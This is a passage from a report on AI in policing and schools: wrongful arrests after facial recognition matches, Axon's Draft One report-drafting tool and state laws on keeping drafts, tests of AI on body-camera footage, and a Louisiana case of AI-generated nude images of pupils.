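| The manager called the suspect a "regular customer", and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days | Nothing about the search |
| Dillon denied everything, said he had never been to the city and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing about the phone call |
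| The suspect's face was angled and partly in shadow in a low-resolution image | The 93% figure, with nothing about the quality of the image |
| The manager had been busy and had not seen or heard the whole encounter | That she gave a description similar to the girl's |
| Department policy treated facial recognition results as "strictly investigative leads" | Nothing about this limit |

Omitting the distance was more serious than omitting the plate search. The plate search is weak evidence, since Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car or missed the cameras. The distance is much stronger evidence, because few people regularly visit a McDonald's five hours' drive from home. A judge who knew both facts would have had an obvious reason to ask whether Dillon was the "regular customer".

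The application disclosed that the police had used facial recognition, but because it didn't explain the score, the disclosure may have made the case against Dillon look stronger. The application also said that the manager had chosen "the same subject" as the software, as though these were two independent identifications.

Some of the allegations are firmer than others. The lawyers quote the investigator's notes and the warrant application, but rely on "information and belief" when they say that the sergeant sent no warning with the result, or that the search used the phone photos. The sergeant's email and the search log would help settle both points. The log could also show who else was on the candidate list, which O'Connell apparently never asked for.

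A Lee County sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. The deputy's body camera recorded Dillon immediately protesting his innocence and his wife saying, "He's never even been up there." The deputy could not explain the evidence against Dillon and answered that "it's all Jacksonville". *Man sues law enforcement* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) reports that Gulf Coast News, a local television station, later obtained the footage.

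The December phone call mattered more because O'Connell could still have checked what Dillon told him before asking for a warrant. Dillon says he described his scar and that O'Connell kept insisting, "I'm convinced it's you." O'Connell's investigation file contains no record of the call. Without a recording, he could dispute Dillon's account of it, but nobody can dispute the body-camera footage.

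Dillon spent a night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year, and Lee County removed his mugshot from its website only after a television reporter intervened. Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal that December. Dillon's lawyers say the department neither investigated the arrest nor retrained its officers.

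They sued in June 2026, asking for damages and changes to police policy. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs FACES, as a defendant. The amended version, filed in July, dropped that sheriff and left the city, the sheriff of Jacksonville, O'Connell and the sergeant who sent the result as defendants.

### When a private company runs the search

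Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested truck driver Jason Killinger in September 2023 after the Peppermill casino's facial recognition system flagged him as a match, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). Killinger sued, and in September 2026 the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up his case. A follow-up article, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026), identifies the department's training and its reliance on private security systems as central issues.

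Training matters because a person suing a city under federal civil rights law has to connect an officer's mistake to the city's policies, customs or training. Employing the officer is not enough to make the city liable. Body-camera video can show how one officer responded to a match, but a court also needs training records, or testimony from officers about what they normally do, to decide whether the department is at fault. A public records request can obtain documents that the police hold, but the casino is not a public body and does not have to release its own records in response.

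A search can involve even more people. Lauren Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe how an investigator at a bank's headquarters emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County, Maryland, that the identification came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her.

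Detectives compared the photos, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants in June 2021, when Williams arrived with her daughter to deliver food. She spent six months in jail and was released in Maryland in December, without a phone or any money, when the last charges collapsed.

Yu and Wessler accuse the police of concealing their use of facial recognition from the court. The accusation is strongest against Montgomery County, whose police knew that software was involved. The other two departments may not have known, and if so, they could not have told a judge. But they could have asked who recognised Williams and how that person knew her.

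Defence lawyers may also not know about the facial recognition search that first led the police to their client. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that by the time prosecutors hand over their evidence, the case may rest on things the police found after the search, such as a vehicle or a confession. A lawyer who sees only that later evidence has no reason to challenge the search.

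### Fifteen known cases

In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after facial recognition searches. Yu and Wessler had listed 14 by name two months earlier. The person added was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had extradited him and held him for nearly three months in an auto theft case.

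Nobody learned of these cases through a system for reporting AI incidents. The harmed people and their lawyers did most of the work:

| Person | Arrest | Public knowledge | Delay | Who brought the case to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | March 2026 | About 8 months | Lipps and her lawyers, with local news |
| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | April 2026 at the latest | Up to 20 months | Dillon and his lawyers, with local television |
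| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | April 2026 at the latest | Up to 31 months | Killinger, through his lawsuit |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 months | The ACLU, in letters to three police departments |

Dillon's amended complaint gives both the date of arrest and the date the arrest became public for 12 of the known cases. The delay between them ranges from two to 58 months, with a median of nine or ten. These figures probably understate the usual delay, because arrests that take many years to become public are not yet on the list. With a delay as long as Williams's, an arrest made in June 2025 would become public in April 2030.

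The count of 15 people was already incomplete when the ACLU published it. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 after a false match and who filed a federal lawsuit at the start of 2026. If the ACLU, which campaigns on the subject and follows it closely, can miss a public lawsuit, it is unlikely to find people who never sued.

Another case emerged in September 2026. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a 38-year-old man, identified by the pseudonym "Nick", whose arrest by Jacksonville officers cost him $45,000. A judge had ordered the authorities to expunge the case. Expungement protects an innocent person from employers and neighbours who might find the arrest, but it also removes evidence that researchers need to count such arrests. Osorio and Nick bring the number of known cases to at least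 17.

The count also leaves out people who say a match was false but cannot prove it. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after a FACES search that gave a low confidence rating. Lynch said the match was wrong, and a court denied him the evidence he needed to challenge the system. The ACLU's list does not include Lynch, who may or may not have been the right man.

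Even a complete list would not show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody systematically counts the searches.

### The Kentucky ruling

Police arrested Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who asked the court to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in November 2026. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

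The judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio could not show such a violation. Meredith saw "good reason" to think a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling on the motion to dismiss does not decide whether Kilmer did anything wrong, and he denies that he did. Judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and consider the evidence later. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

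Much will depend on what counts as corroboration. In Dillon's case, the police can point to a manager who was 100% sure when she picked Dillon from a lineup. His lawyers reply that she merely repeated the software's mistake, because it had supplied a lookalike. If courts accept any lineup as corroboration, officers could satisfy the Kentucky rule with a step that adds almost no evidence. More than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a photo lineup after a false match.

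A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet also tells departments to keep records of all facial recognition examinations and to follow the rules on evidence that might help a defendant. It allows only software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated, and leaves a blank for each department to fill in a minimum accuracy. The records would probably help someone like Osorio more than a minimum accuracy would, since software that rejects 99.999% of innocent people could still return 100 of them in a large search.

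### Is a match only a lead?

Police leaders generally agree that officers should not arrest someone on a match alone. In response to Dillon's lawsuit, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said any officer who treated a result as grounds for arrest was solely to blame. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for bringing him nothing more than a facial recognition hit.

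The records support part of this defence. West Fargo had the same lead as Fargo and charged nobody. In Dillon's case, the investigator already had the facts that should have stopped him but left them out of the warrant application, and better software would not have prevented that. Under the policies in Florence and Jacksonville Beach, a result was only a lead. Officers who followed these policies carefully would probably have avoided all three arrests.

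But a sergeant in Waters's own office, who handled facial recognition requests for other departments, told O'Connell about a "93% match", according to O'Connell's notes. The Pinellas office says nobody should use that language. Waters's officers also arrested Richardson and Nick, so one careless investigator in Jacksonville Beach cannot explain those arrests.

The written policy was also vague. It required officers in Jacksonville Beach to make their own "identity determination" but didn't specify what evidence they needed and included no warning about lineups. O'Connell could have believed that the manager's choice met this requirement.

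A facial recognition search of millions of photos exposes people to suspicion in places where they have never been, and it selects the ones a witness is most likely to mistake for the culprit, so the software is not quite a neutral source of tips. Witnesses and detectives misidentified people long before facial recognition existed, but they usually had some reason to consider a suspect, such as a nearby address or a previous arrest in the area. O'Connell had no reason to think of a crab fisherman in Fort Myers until a search produced his name.

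Each organisation has also been able to blame someone else for the failure. Pinellas blamed the officer, and Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to seek a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. Fargo's detectives relied on a search by West Fargo, which said it had only shared what Fargo requested. Lawsuits can force these organisations to answer in the same court, although Dillon's lawsuit no longer includes the database's operator.

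Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match. He sued, and under the settlement, Detroit police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology.

Detroit's rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon unless O'Connell had found other evidence. It is a better safeguard than telling officers that a match is only a lead, because it specifies a combination of evidence that is not enough for a warrant. It should also cover cases like Kimberlee Williams's, in which detectives just looked at two photos and decided that they showed the same woman, because a detective is no better placed than a witness to notice that the software has found a lookalike.

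## Police reports drafted by AI from body-camera audio

Robert Dillon's lawyers could show what a warrant application had left out because the investigator's notes survived. When AI drafts a police report, the equivalent record is often lost. Draft One, a widely used tool from the body-camera company Axon, writes reports from the camera's audio and discards its first draft unless the police department has chosen to keep it.

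### From recording to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a draft report. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, which the officer can type or dictate. It then writes a first-person narrative from the officer's point of view.

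Draft One uses the transcript, not the video, so it misses anything nobody mentioned. It marks some of these gaps with the word "INSERT" and a prompt for the missing information. Axon encourages officers to describe what they see while the camera is running. This produces fuller drafts, but an officer who says "he's reaching for something" puts that interpretation into the transcript even if it is wrong.

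The officer must deal with every prompt before submitting the report. They must also type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the text and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection". Departments can add other checks. One setting inserts absurd sentences in the draft, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer could pass this check by rearranging sentences without correcting anything.

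By default, Draft One does not draft reports about felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, although departments can lift both limits. It applies these limits based on the officer's answers. If an officer changes an answer to get a draft, the log records the change, but a supervisor has to check the log to find out.

A department that leaves the retention settings alone keeps some of the records that an investigator would want:

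| Record | Does it survive by default? |
|---|---|
| Body-camera recording | Yes, until the department's retention period ends |
| Details the officer typed or dictated for the draft | No, and no setting saves them |
| The software's first draft | No |
| Versions between the first draft and the final report | No, and no setting saves them |
| Log of the request for a draft and the officer's signature | Yes |
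| Final report | Yes |

### The officer who turned into a frog

The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report comes from Utah. In late October 2025, Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a report in which an officer turned into a frog and a magic book began granting wishes. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Sever had heard about it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, Utah. Sever said the software had picked up a Harry Potter film from a television in the background.

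FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* says the police report mentioning a frog came from Heber City. A sergeant there said the film was *The Princess and the Frog*. The story is mainly about Code Four, a rival to Draft One that uses video as well as audio. It does not make clear which product wrote the draft. WDBO, a radio station in Orlando, later blamed Draft One.

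Heber City began testing both products in early November, after Sever spoke to the council, so the draft he described can't have come from those tests. Either two Utah departments had a report about a frog within weeks of each other, or the story changed as people repeated it.

The frog may have been a planted error rather than a transcription error. If West Jordan was using Draft One with planted errors switched on, a magic book that grants wishes would be similar to the planted squirrels. A saved first draft could settle this, because Axon adds the planted sentences after the AI has finished and leaves them out of the saved copy.

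### A false sentence with two possible authors

An ordinary mistake in a report is harder to notice than an absurd one, such as a mention of a frog, and more likely to lead to a prosecution. In an invented example, an officer questions a shopper about a missing jacket. The shopper says "yeah" while the officer is talking, to show that she is listening, then explains that she paid for it. The report says that she admitted taking it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group, raised this kind of error as a risk of drafting reports from audio.

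If someone watches the recording, it can show that the shopper never confessed, but not who wrote the sentence saying that she did. The officer can say that the software misunderstood her and that he overlooked the mistake. Axon can reply that he reviewed the report and signed it. The log shows that he requested a draft and later typed his name, which is consistent with both accounts.

It is reasonable to make the officer who signs a report responsible for correcting it, but a police chief also needs to know who wrote a false statement to judge whether the officer was careless or dishonest. EFF warns that the technology makes it difficult to determine whether an officer is lying about which parts the AI wrote. Authorship also affects which other reports need checking. If the officer invented a confession, his earlier cases should be reviewed. If the software tends to turn "yeah" into an admission,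 reports by every officer who uses it may contain the same mistake.

Asking the officer may not help much either. David Ferguson, who directs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that people absorb each other's observations when they compare notes, and that an officer could similarly absorb what the software wrote. By the trial, the officer might sincerely remember a confession that he first read in a draft.

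Saving the first draft would often show whether the officer or the AI wrote a statement. If the draft says that the shopper "said yeah" and the final report says that she confessed, the officer made the change. But a confession that is already in the draft may still have come from the officer, because Draft One blends details that officers type or dictate into the narrative. Axon does not store those details, and the log records only that the officer provided some.

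### EFF's investigation and Axon's response

EFF used public records requests to find out how closely police departments could monitor their own use of Draft One. It obtained reports, emails, purchasing documents, policies and software settings, and compared them with Axon's manuals. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not list the reports that officers had written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires every such report to include a disclosure, so it was able to search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

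Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-drafted reports after a journalist asked for them. An Axon representative first told them that there was no filter for finding these reports, then wrote that the company tracked them internally and had exported the data. Axon therefore had a list that the police could not produce themselves. Axon (2025) also describes software that summarises officers' edits, removes personal details and keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. These insights could help Axon learn which mistakes are common, but a defendant could not use them to find out who wrote a particular sentence.

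An Axon product manager had already explained at a roundtable that the company did not store first drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee pointed out that nobody expects officers to save every draft they type in a word processor. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, while a word-processed report has only one. EFF has the better argument, because a false confession in a Draft One report could have been made up by the software, which isn't a possibility with a word processor.

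EFF asked Axon for further clarification and had received no answer when it published its findings in July 2025. In a newsletter later that year, Axon (2025) defended the product's transparency in general terms, writing that its audit trails, signatures and customisable disclosures ensure AI support is "always visible and human-verified". That is an overstatement, because departments can turn the disclosure off and officers can delete it from a draft.

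Axon has since dealt with some of the criticism. EFF found no way to export a list of everyone who used Draft One, but the 2026 guide describes a department-wide usage report. Axon also introduced an option to save first drafts, which it scheduled for December 2025.

### What Utah and California require

Axon linked the new option to legislation on keeping drafts. California's law, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, it applies when AI drafts a report from a body camera, a vehicle camera or an officer's dictation. Utah had passed the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as SB 180, a few months earlier. The two laws have similar rules on disclosure and very different rules on records:

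| Subject | Utah, from May 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must say that it contains AI-generated content | The report must state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it |
| Officer's declaration | The author has read and reviewed it for accuracy | The officer has reviewed it and the facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No requirement | The agency must keep it as long as the official report |
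| Audit trail | No requirement | The agency must record who used the AI and which footage or audio it used |
| Vendor's use of the data | No requirement | The vendor may not share or use it beyond the agency's purposes, with some exceptions |

Under Utah's law, the shopper would learn that AI had helped write the report. California's law would also allow her lawyer to ask for the first draft, which *Penal Code section 13663* defines as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". That definition does not quite fit a draft that already contains an officer's typed notes, and a department could save that draft without saving the notes.

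EFF welcomed the law and said that departments would have to get Axon to change Draft One, save the drafts themselves, or stop using the product. Axon changed it and offered the new option to police across the United States, so one state's law gave departments elsewhere a way to keep evidence that the company had previously chosen to discard.

The option was still off by default in May 2026, so departments in California have to turn it on. For departments that write their drafts in Axon's evidence system, a second setting can undo the option's effect by deleting a draft when the department deletes the recordings behind it. With that setting on, a department that discarded a routine recording after 90 days but kept the report for ten years would lose the draft and break California's rule. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than recordings to leave this setting off.

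It is unclear how many departments have chosen the right settings. EFF promised to monitor compliance, but most of the information made public since then is about what the software can do. Lawyers could check compliance one case at a time by requesting first drafts. A state auditor could check it faster by asking every department for its settings and a sample of drafts.

Some prosecutors have avoided the problem by refusing AI-drafted reports. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance. This rule depends on officers disclosing their use of AI, because prosecutors would otherwise struggle to recognise such a report.

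### Does it save time?

Axon says Draft One halves the time officers spend writing reports, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). The best early test of such claims was a randomised controlled trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, which the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues published in 2024. They studied 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, and found no significant difference in the time officers took with and without AI assistance. They also compared more than 6,000 reports from a full year and got the same result.

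The trial tested software that is now at least two years old. Later evidence is more mixed, and most of it comes from departments' own trials, which did not assign officers or reports at random. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months, found that it did not save time and decided not to keep it. In Heber City, a sergeant said a report that would have taken an hour took eight minutes. Another estimated that Code Four saved six to eight hours a week. These officers may be right about their own work, but people who enjoy a new tool are more likely to remember the reports that went well.

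The estimated savings also have to fit within the time officers spend on reports. Axon and Code Four put that at up to 40% of working time, or 16 hours of a 40-hour week. Halving it would save eight hours. Axon's newsletter claims savings of up to 15 hours a week, which would leave an officer who now spends 16 hours on reports about one hour to write all of them.

Differences in how carefully officers checked the drafts may explain some of the disagreement. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, ran a 90-day trial with six deputies and turned on the setting that plants errors in drafts, which forced deputies to read each one closely. This reduced the time savings, and the office dropped the product. Heber City had the setting off, and its chief did not know it existed. The two trials involved too few officers and had no common measure of time, so they can't establish the cause, but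 Heber City may have saved more time partly because its officers spent less time looking for mistakes.

Police departments remain interested in using AI to write reports. San Diego's police banned AI-written reports early in 2026 but on 31 July asked vendors for information about tools to help write them. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (Mcwhinney, 2026) gives the estimated value of a contract as $500,000 to $3 million. In Michigan, WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) reports that a small but growing number of departments use AI, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

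### AI that watches the video

Audio can't show whether an officer drew a gun in silence. Software that analyses the video might, and it could also help departments search recordings that nobody has time to watch. *EgoPolice* (Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models analyse this footage.

Researchers, most of them at Princeton University, collected 185 hours of public footage from police in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. Twelve AI models then classified the clips or answered multiple-choice questions about them. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the best models identified what was happening in a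 one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst did so 11% of the time. Even the best had trouble recognising a drawn weapon. The researchers blame training on staged, well-lit video, which looks very different from the blurred, shaky footage of a real struggle.

The models included versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones. The researchers did not test the specialised products that companies sell to police. The results are therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a tool a department might buy now, but they give departments good reason to ask vendors for that figure.

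An error rate has different consequences when software searches footage in bulk. Suppose ten of 10,000 one-minute clips show a drawn gun, and a model correctly classifies 77% of the clips with guns and 77% of those without. It would flag about eight of the ten real cases and 2,298 clips with no gun. Reviewers would have about 38 hours of video to watch instead of 167, but they would probably never see the other two guns. A department that treated the unflagged clips as cleared would be worse informed than one that admitted it had not watched them. A department could estimate how much the model misses by checking a random sample of the unflagged clips.

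Language alone can be useful for this work. In 2013 a federal court found the New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used language models to look for stops in the department's body-camera recordings, including stops that officers had not documented. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops by watching a quarter of the footage they normally would. Watching a random quarter would find about 25% of them. An auditor who looked only at police reports would find none, because undocumented stops have no reports.

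Newer systems analyze video as well as audio. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tested several on British police footage, and the best had an F1 score of 63.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of reported events that happened with the share of real events that the system reported. If the two shares were equal, about 37% of the reported events would be false, and the system would miss about 37% of the real ones. The paper argues that police should use such tools only if people can trace each claim to the footage, see where the system fails and contest what it reports.

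*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the police in Rochester, New York, that does part of this. It analyses sound and video together in 30-second windows. When an officer asks a question, it finds the relevant windows and must re-examine them before citing them in an answer. If each sentence of a drafted report were similarly linked to a moment in the recording, the shopper's lawyer could go straight to the "yeah". OmniEye runs on a single graphics card, so even a small department could probably afford the hardware. But its developers share the source code only with verified law-enforcement and public-safety agencies, so a defence lawyer who wanted to know why it had missed something would have to ask the police.

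## AI-generated nude images in a Louisiana school

On 26 August 2025, several girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, reported hearing that boys were sharing AI-generated nude images of them. By the end of the school day, nobody had found any of the images. That afternoon one of the girls, who was 13, hit a boy on the school bus, and a video of the fight appeared on Facebook.

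The school district expelled her. Detectives later found images of eight girls and two adults, and charged two boys.

### Seven hours at school

*13-year-old girl attacked a boy* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025), an Associated Press report, reconstructs the day partly from a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing. At about 7 a.m., she went with two friends to the guidance counsellor to support them, not yet knowing that there were images of her too. None of the girls had seen the images, but they had heard about them from boys at school. They accused a classmate and two pupils from other schools of creating the images and spreading them on Snapchat, and possibly TikTok.

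The principal found no pupil who would admit involvement. A sheriff's deputy who worked at the school searched social media but found nothing. WBRZ's *Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office shares update on investigation into AI nude images* (2025) quotes the sheriff's initial report, which mentions only a TikTok video. A deputy can search for a public TikTok video, but only the sender and recipients can see a private Snapchat message, and the app deletes it soon after they view it. The deputy's failed search was therefore weak evidence that the images did not exist.

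More girls came forward during the day. The 13-year-old went back to the counsellor in the afternoon and asked to call her father, but she says staff refused. The principal checked again at 2 p.m. and still had no pictures.

About fifteen minutes later the girl boarded the bus, where she says she saw the boy showing the images to a friend. A photo taken on the bus supports her account. She slapped him, hit him again and asked why she was the only one doing this. Two other pupils hit him, and then she punched and stomped on him.

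### How the fight led to the images

The video of the fight caused an outcry on Facebook, where people demanded that the school punish the pupils who had attacked the boy. According to *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (2025), a joint statement by the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office and the school district, deputies responded to the video by taking statements and obtaining search warrants for phones and social media accounts, and discovered the images in the process.

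Staff could not see the images because they were shared on Snapchat, but copies still existed. Officials had planned to resume their inquiry the next morning and might have found the copies even if the fight had not happened. An earlier statement, the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025), gives the girls' complaint a larger role and says detectives opened an investigation on 26 August after boys reportedly shared the images. The warrant applications would show whether detectives were looking for the images or for evidence about the fight.

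| | The images | The fight |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence was | Private messages, phones and accounts | A pupil's video on Facebook, and the bus camera |
| Who could see it that day | Pupils who received or saw the images | Anyone who found the Facebook post |
| What officials needed to get it | Search warrants | Access to Facebook |
| Criminal charges | Ten counts against one boy after 20 days, and ten against another in December | None |
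| Known school discipline | None | Expulsion of the girl |

Detectives charged the first boy on 15 September with unlawfully disseminating images created by AI. The number of counts matches the number of people in the images. The same day, a disciplinary panel expelled the girl. The sheriff decided not to charge her because of the "totality of the circumstances".

The bus camera recorded the fight and may also have recorded the sharing. Superintendent Jarod Martin told the school board that its video showed at least six pupils circulating the images. It is unclear when district officials first watched that part. If they saw it before the hearing, they had evidence at the time that the girl's complaint was true.

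### The school's reasons

The district says it followed its procedures. Staff interviewed several pupils, contacted parents and saw no reason to delay dismissal because nobody had threatened violence. At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone and why the boy had ridden the same bus as the girl. The principal answered that "kids lie a lot" and that there were no pictures when she checked at 2 p.m.

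Searching the phone was legally difficult. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, school staff can search a pupil's belongings if they have reasonable grounds to expect evidence that the pupil broke a rule. Police generally need a warrant to search a phone, and it is less clear which standard applies to a deputy who works in a school. Second-hand accounts from several girls might have justified a limited search by staff, but a cautious principal had good reason to leave the phone to detectives.

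Staff could have asked the boy to sit apart from the girls on the bus, or to go home another way, without proving anything against him. They could have reversed that decision the next day if the complaint turned out to be false. The principal's doubts were a reason not to punish him yet, but they do not explain why staff took no precaution.

The district was also poorly prepared. It was only beginning to write AI policies, its schools' AI guidance dealt mainly with academic work, and its cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018.

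Privacy law partly explains why the public cannot tell whether the school punished the boy severely or not at all. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally forbids schools that receive federal money from releasing a pupil's education records, including discipline records, without a parent's consent. The girl's lawyers allege that the boy avoided discipline. SAN's *How deepfake nudes of a Louisiana teen led to her expulsion* reports that he moved to another school, but does not give a source or indicate whether the move was a punishment.

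FERPA restricts what schools disclose but does not stop them from investigating. A state could publish how many reports of sexual deepfakes its schools received in a year, and how many led to discipline, without identifying a pupil. A total from one middle school would be harder to publish safely, because everyone there might know which pupils were involved.

### The family's objections

The girl's father says she was a victim of the pictures, of a school that did not believe her, of the decision to put her on that bus, and of the expulsion. Her family does not deny that she hit the boy, but they object that the school expelled her for the fight after failing to act on the earlier complaint.

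The district originally wanted to exclude her for 89 school days. At the alternative school she began skipping meals and completed no online work for several days, and her father found treatment for her depression and anxiety. By the time the school board heard her appeal on 5 November, she could have returned to Sixth Ward on probation, but the district wanted her to stay away for another 12 weeks because she had missed assignments.

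Martin told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". That fairly describes what happened on the bus, and the boy was entitled to protection from a serious attack. But it does not justify the extra 12 weeks, which the district sought because of schoolwork the girl had missed before she got treatment. The board let her return immediately. One member said he disliked much of what he saw in the video but was trying to consider what she had gone through that day.

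### Where the case stands

The girl returned to Sixth Ward on 7 November 2025, more than ten weeks after the fight. Probation barred her from sports and dances until 29 January 2026. KPEL 96.5, a local radio station, reported that the board kept the expulsion on her record.

The board meeting also made the case public. The sheriff announced the first boy's charges on 10 November, eight weeks after bringing them, and said he was doing so because of the publicity. The family told CBS News that they planned to sue the district in federal court. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that they have done so, and the outcome of the boys' cases is not public.

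The clearest result is a change in state law. According to *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, the Lafourche case prompted the Louisiana Legislature to pass *House Bill No. 119* (2026), which took effect on 1 August. Sharing an AI-generated nude image of someone under 17 can now bring five years in prison, up from six months. The law also makes possessing such an image a separate crime.

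The longer sentences would not apply to many middle-school pupils, because the law sends offenders under 14 only to the juvenile system. The law may affect schools most directly by requiring principals to explain these crimes to pupils in grade six and above, and to their parents, within the first five days of each school year.

The ban on possession could also discourage pupils from keeping evidence. It exempts people who receive an image unintentionally, but has no explicit exception for someone who saves one to show a teacher. A prosecutor would probably not charge a girl who photographed a boy's screen to prove that he had pictures of her friends. Still, schools should tell pupils how to report an image without copying it.

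A second law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 346* (2026), forbids pupils and school staff from using deepfakes to harass a pupil. Neither law requires a school to investigate a complaint or separate the pupils involved, but the second requires the state education board to write rules, which could include those duties.

The family's lawyer, Gregory Miller, wants the companies that make the software to be liable as well. In *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026), he calls for a way to keep 13-year-olds from accessing these programs. The sheriff's statements do not name the program the boys used, so the public cannot ask its maker what safeguards it had.

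### How often schools hear of such images

Surveys differ in whom they ask and whether they count victims, creators or rumours. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, asked pupils and teachers whether they had heard of deepfakes of people associated with their school. It repeated the survey the following year for *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, asked about victims for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Common Sense Media asked about people who create the images for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026).

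| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023–24 school year | 1,316 pupils and 1,006 teachers | Have you heard of any deepfake of someone associated with your school? | 40% of pupils, 29% of teachers |
| Same survey | The same pupils | Have you heard of a sexual deepfake of such a person? | 15% |
| Laird and colleagues, 2024–25 school year | 1,030 pupils and 806 teachers | The same question about sexual deepfakes | 12% of pupils, 21% of teachers |
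| Thorn, 2025 | 1,200 young people, including teens | Do you personally know a victim, and have you been one? | 10% of teens know one, 6% have been one |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 teens aged 13 to 17 | "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" | 18% |

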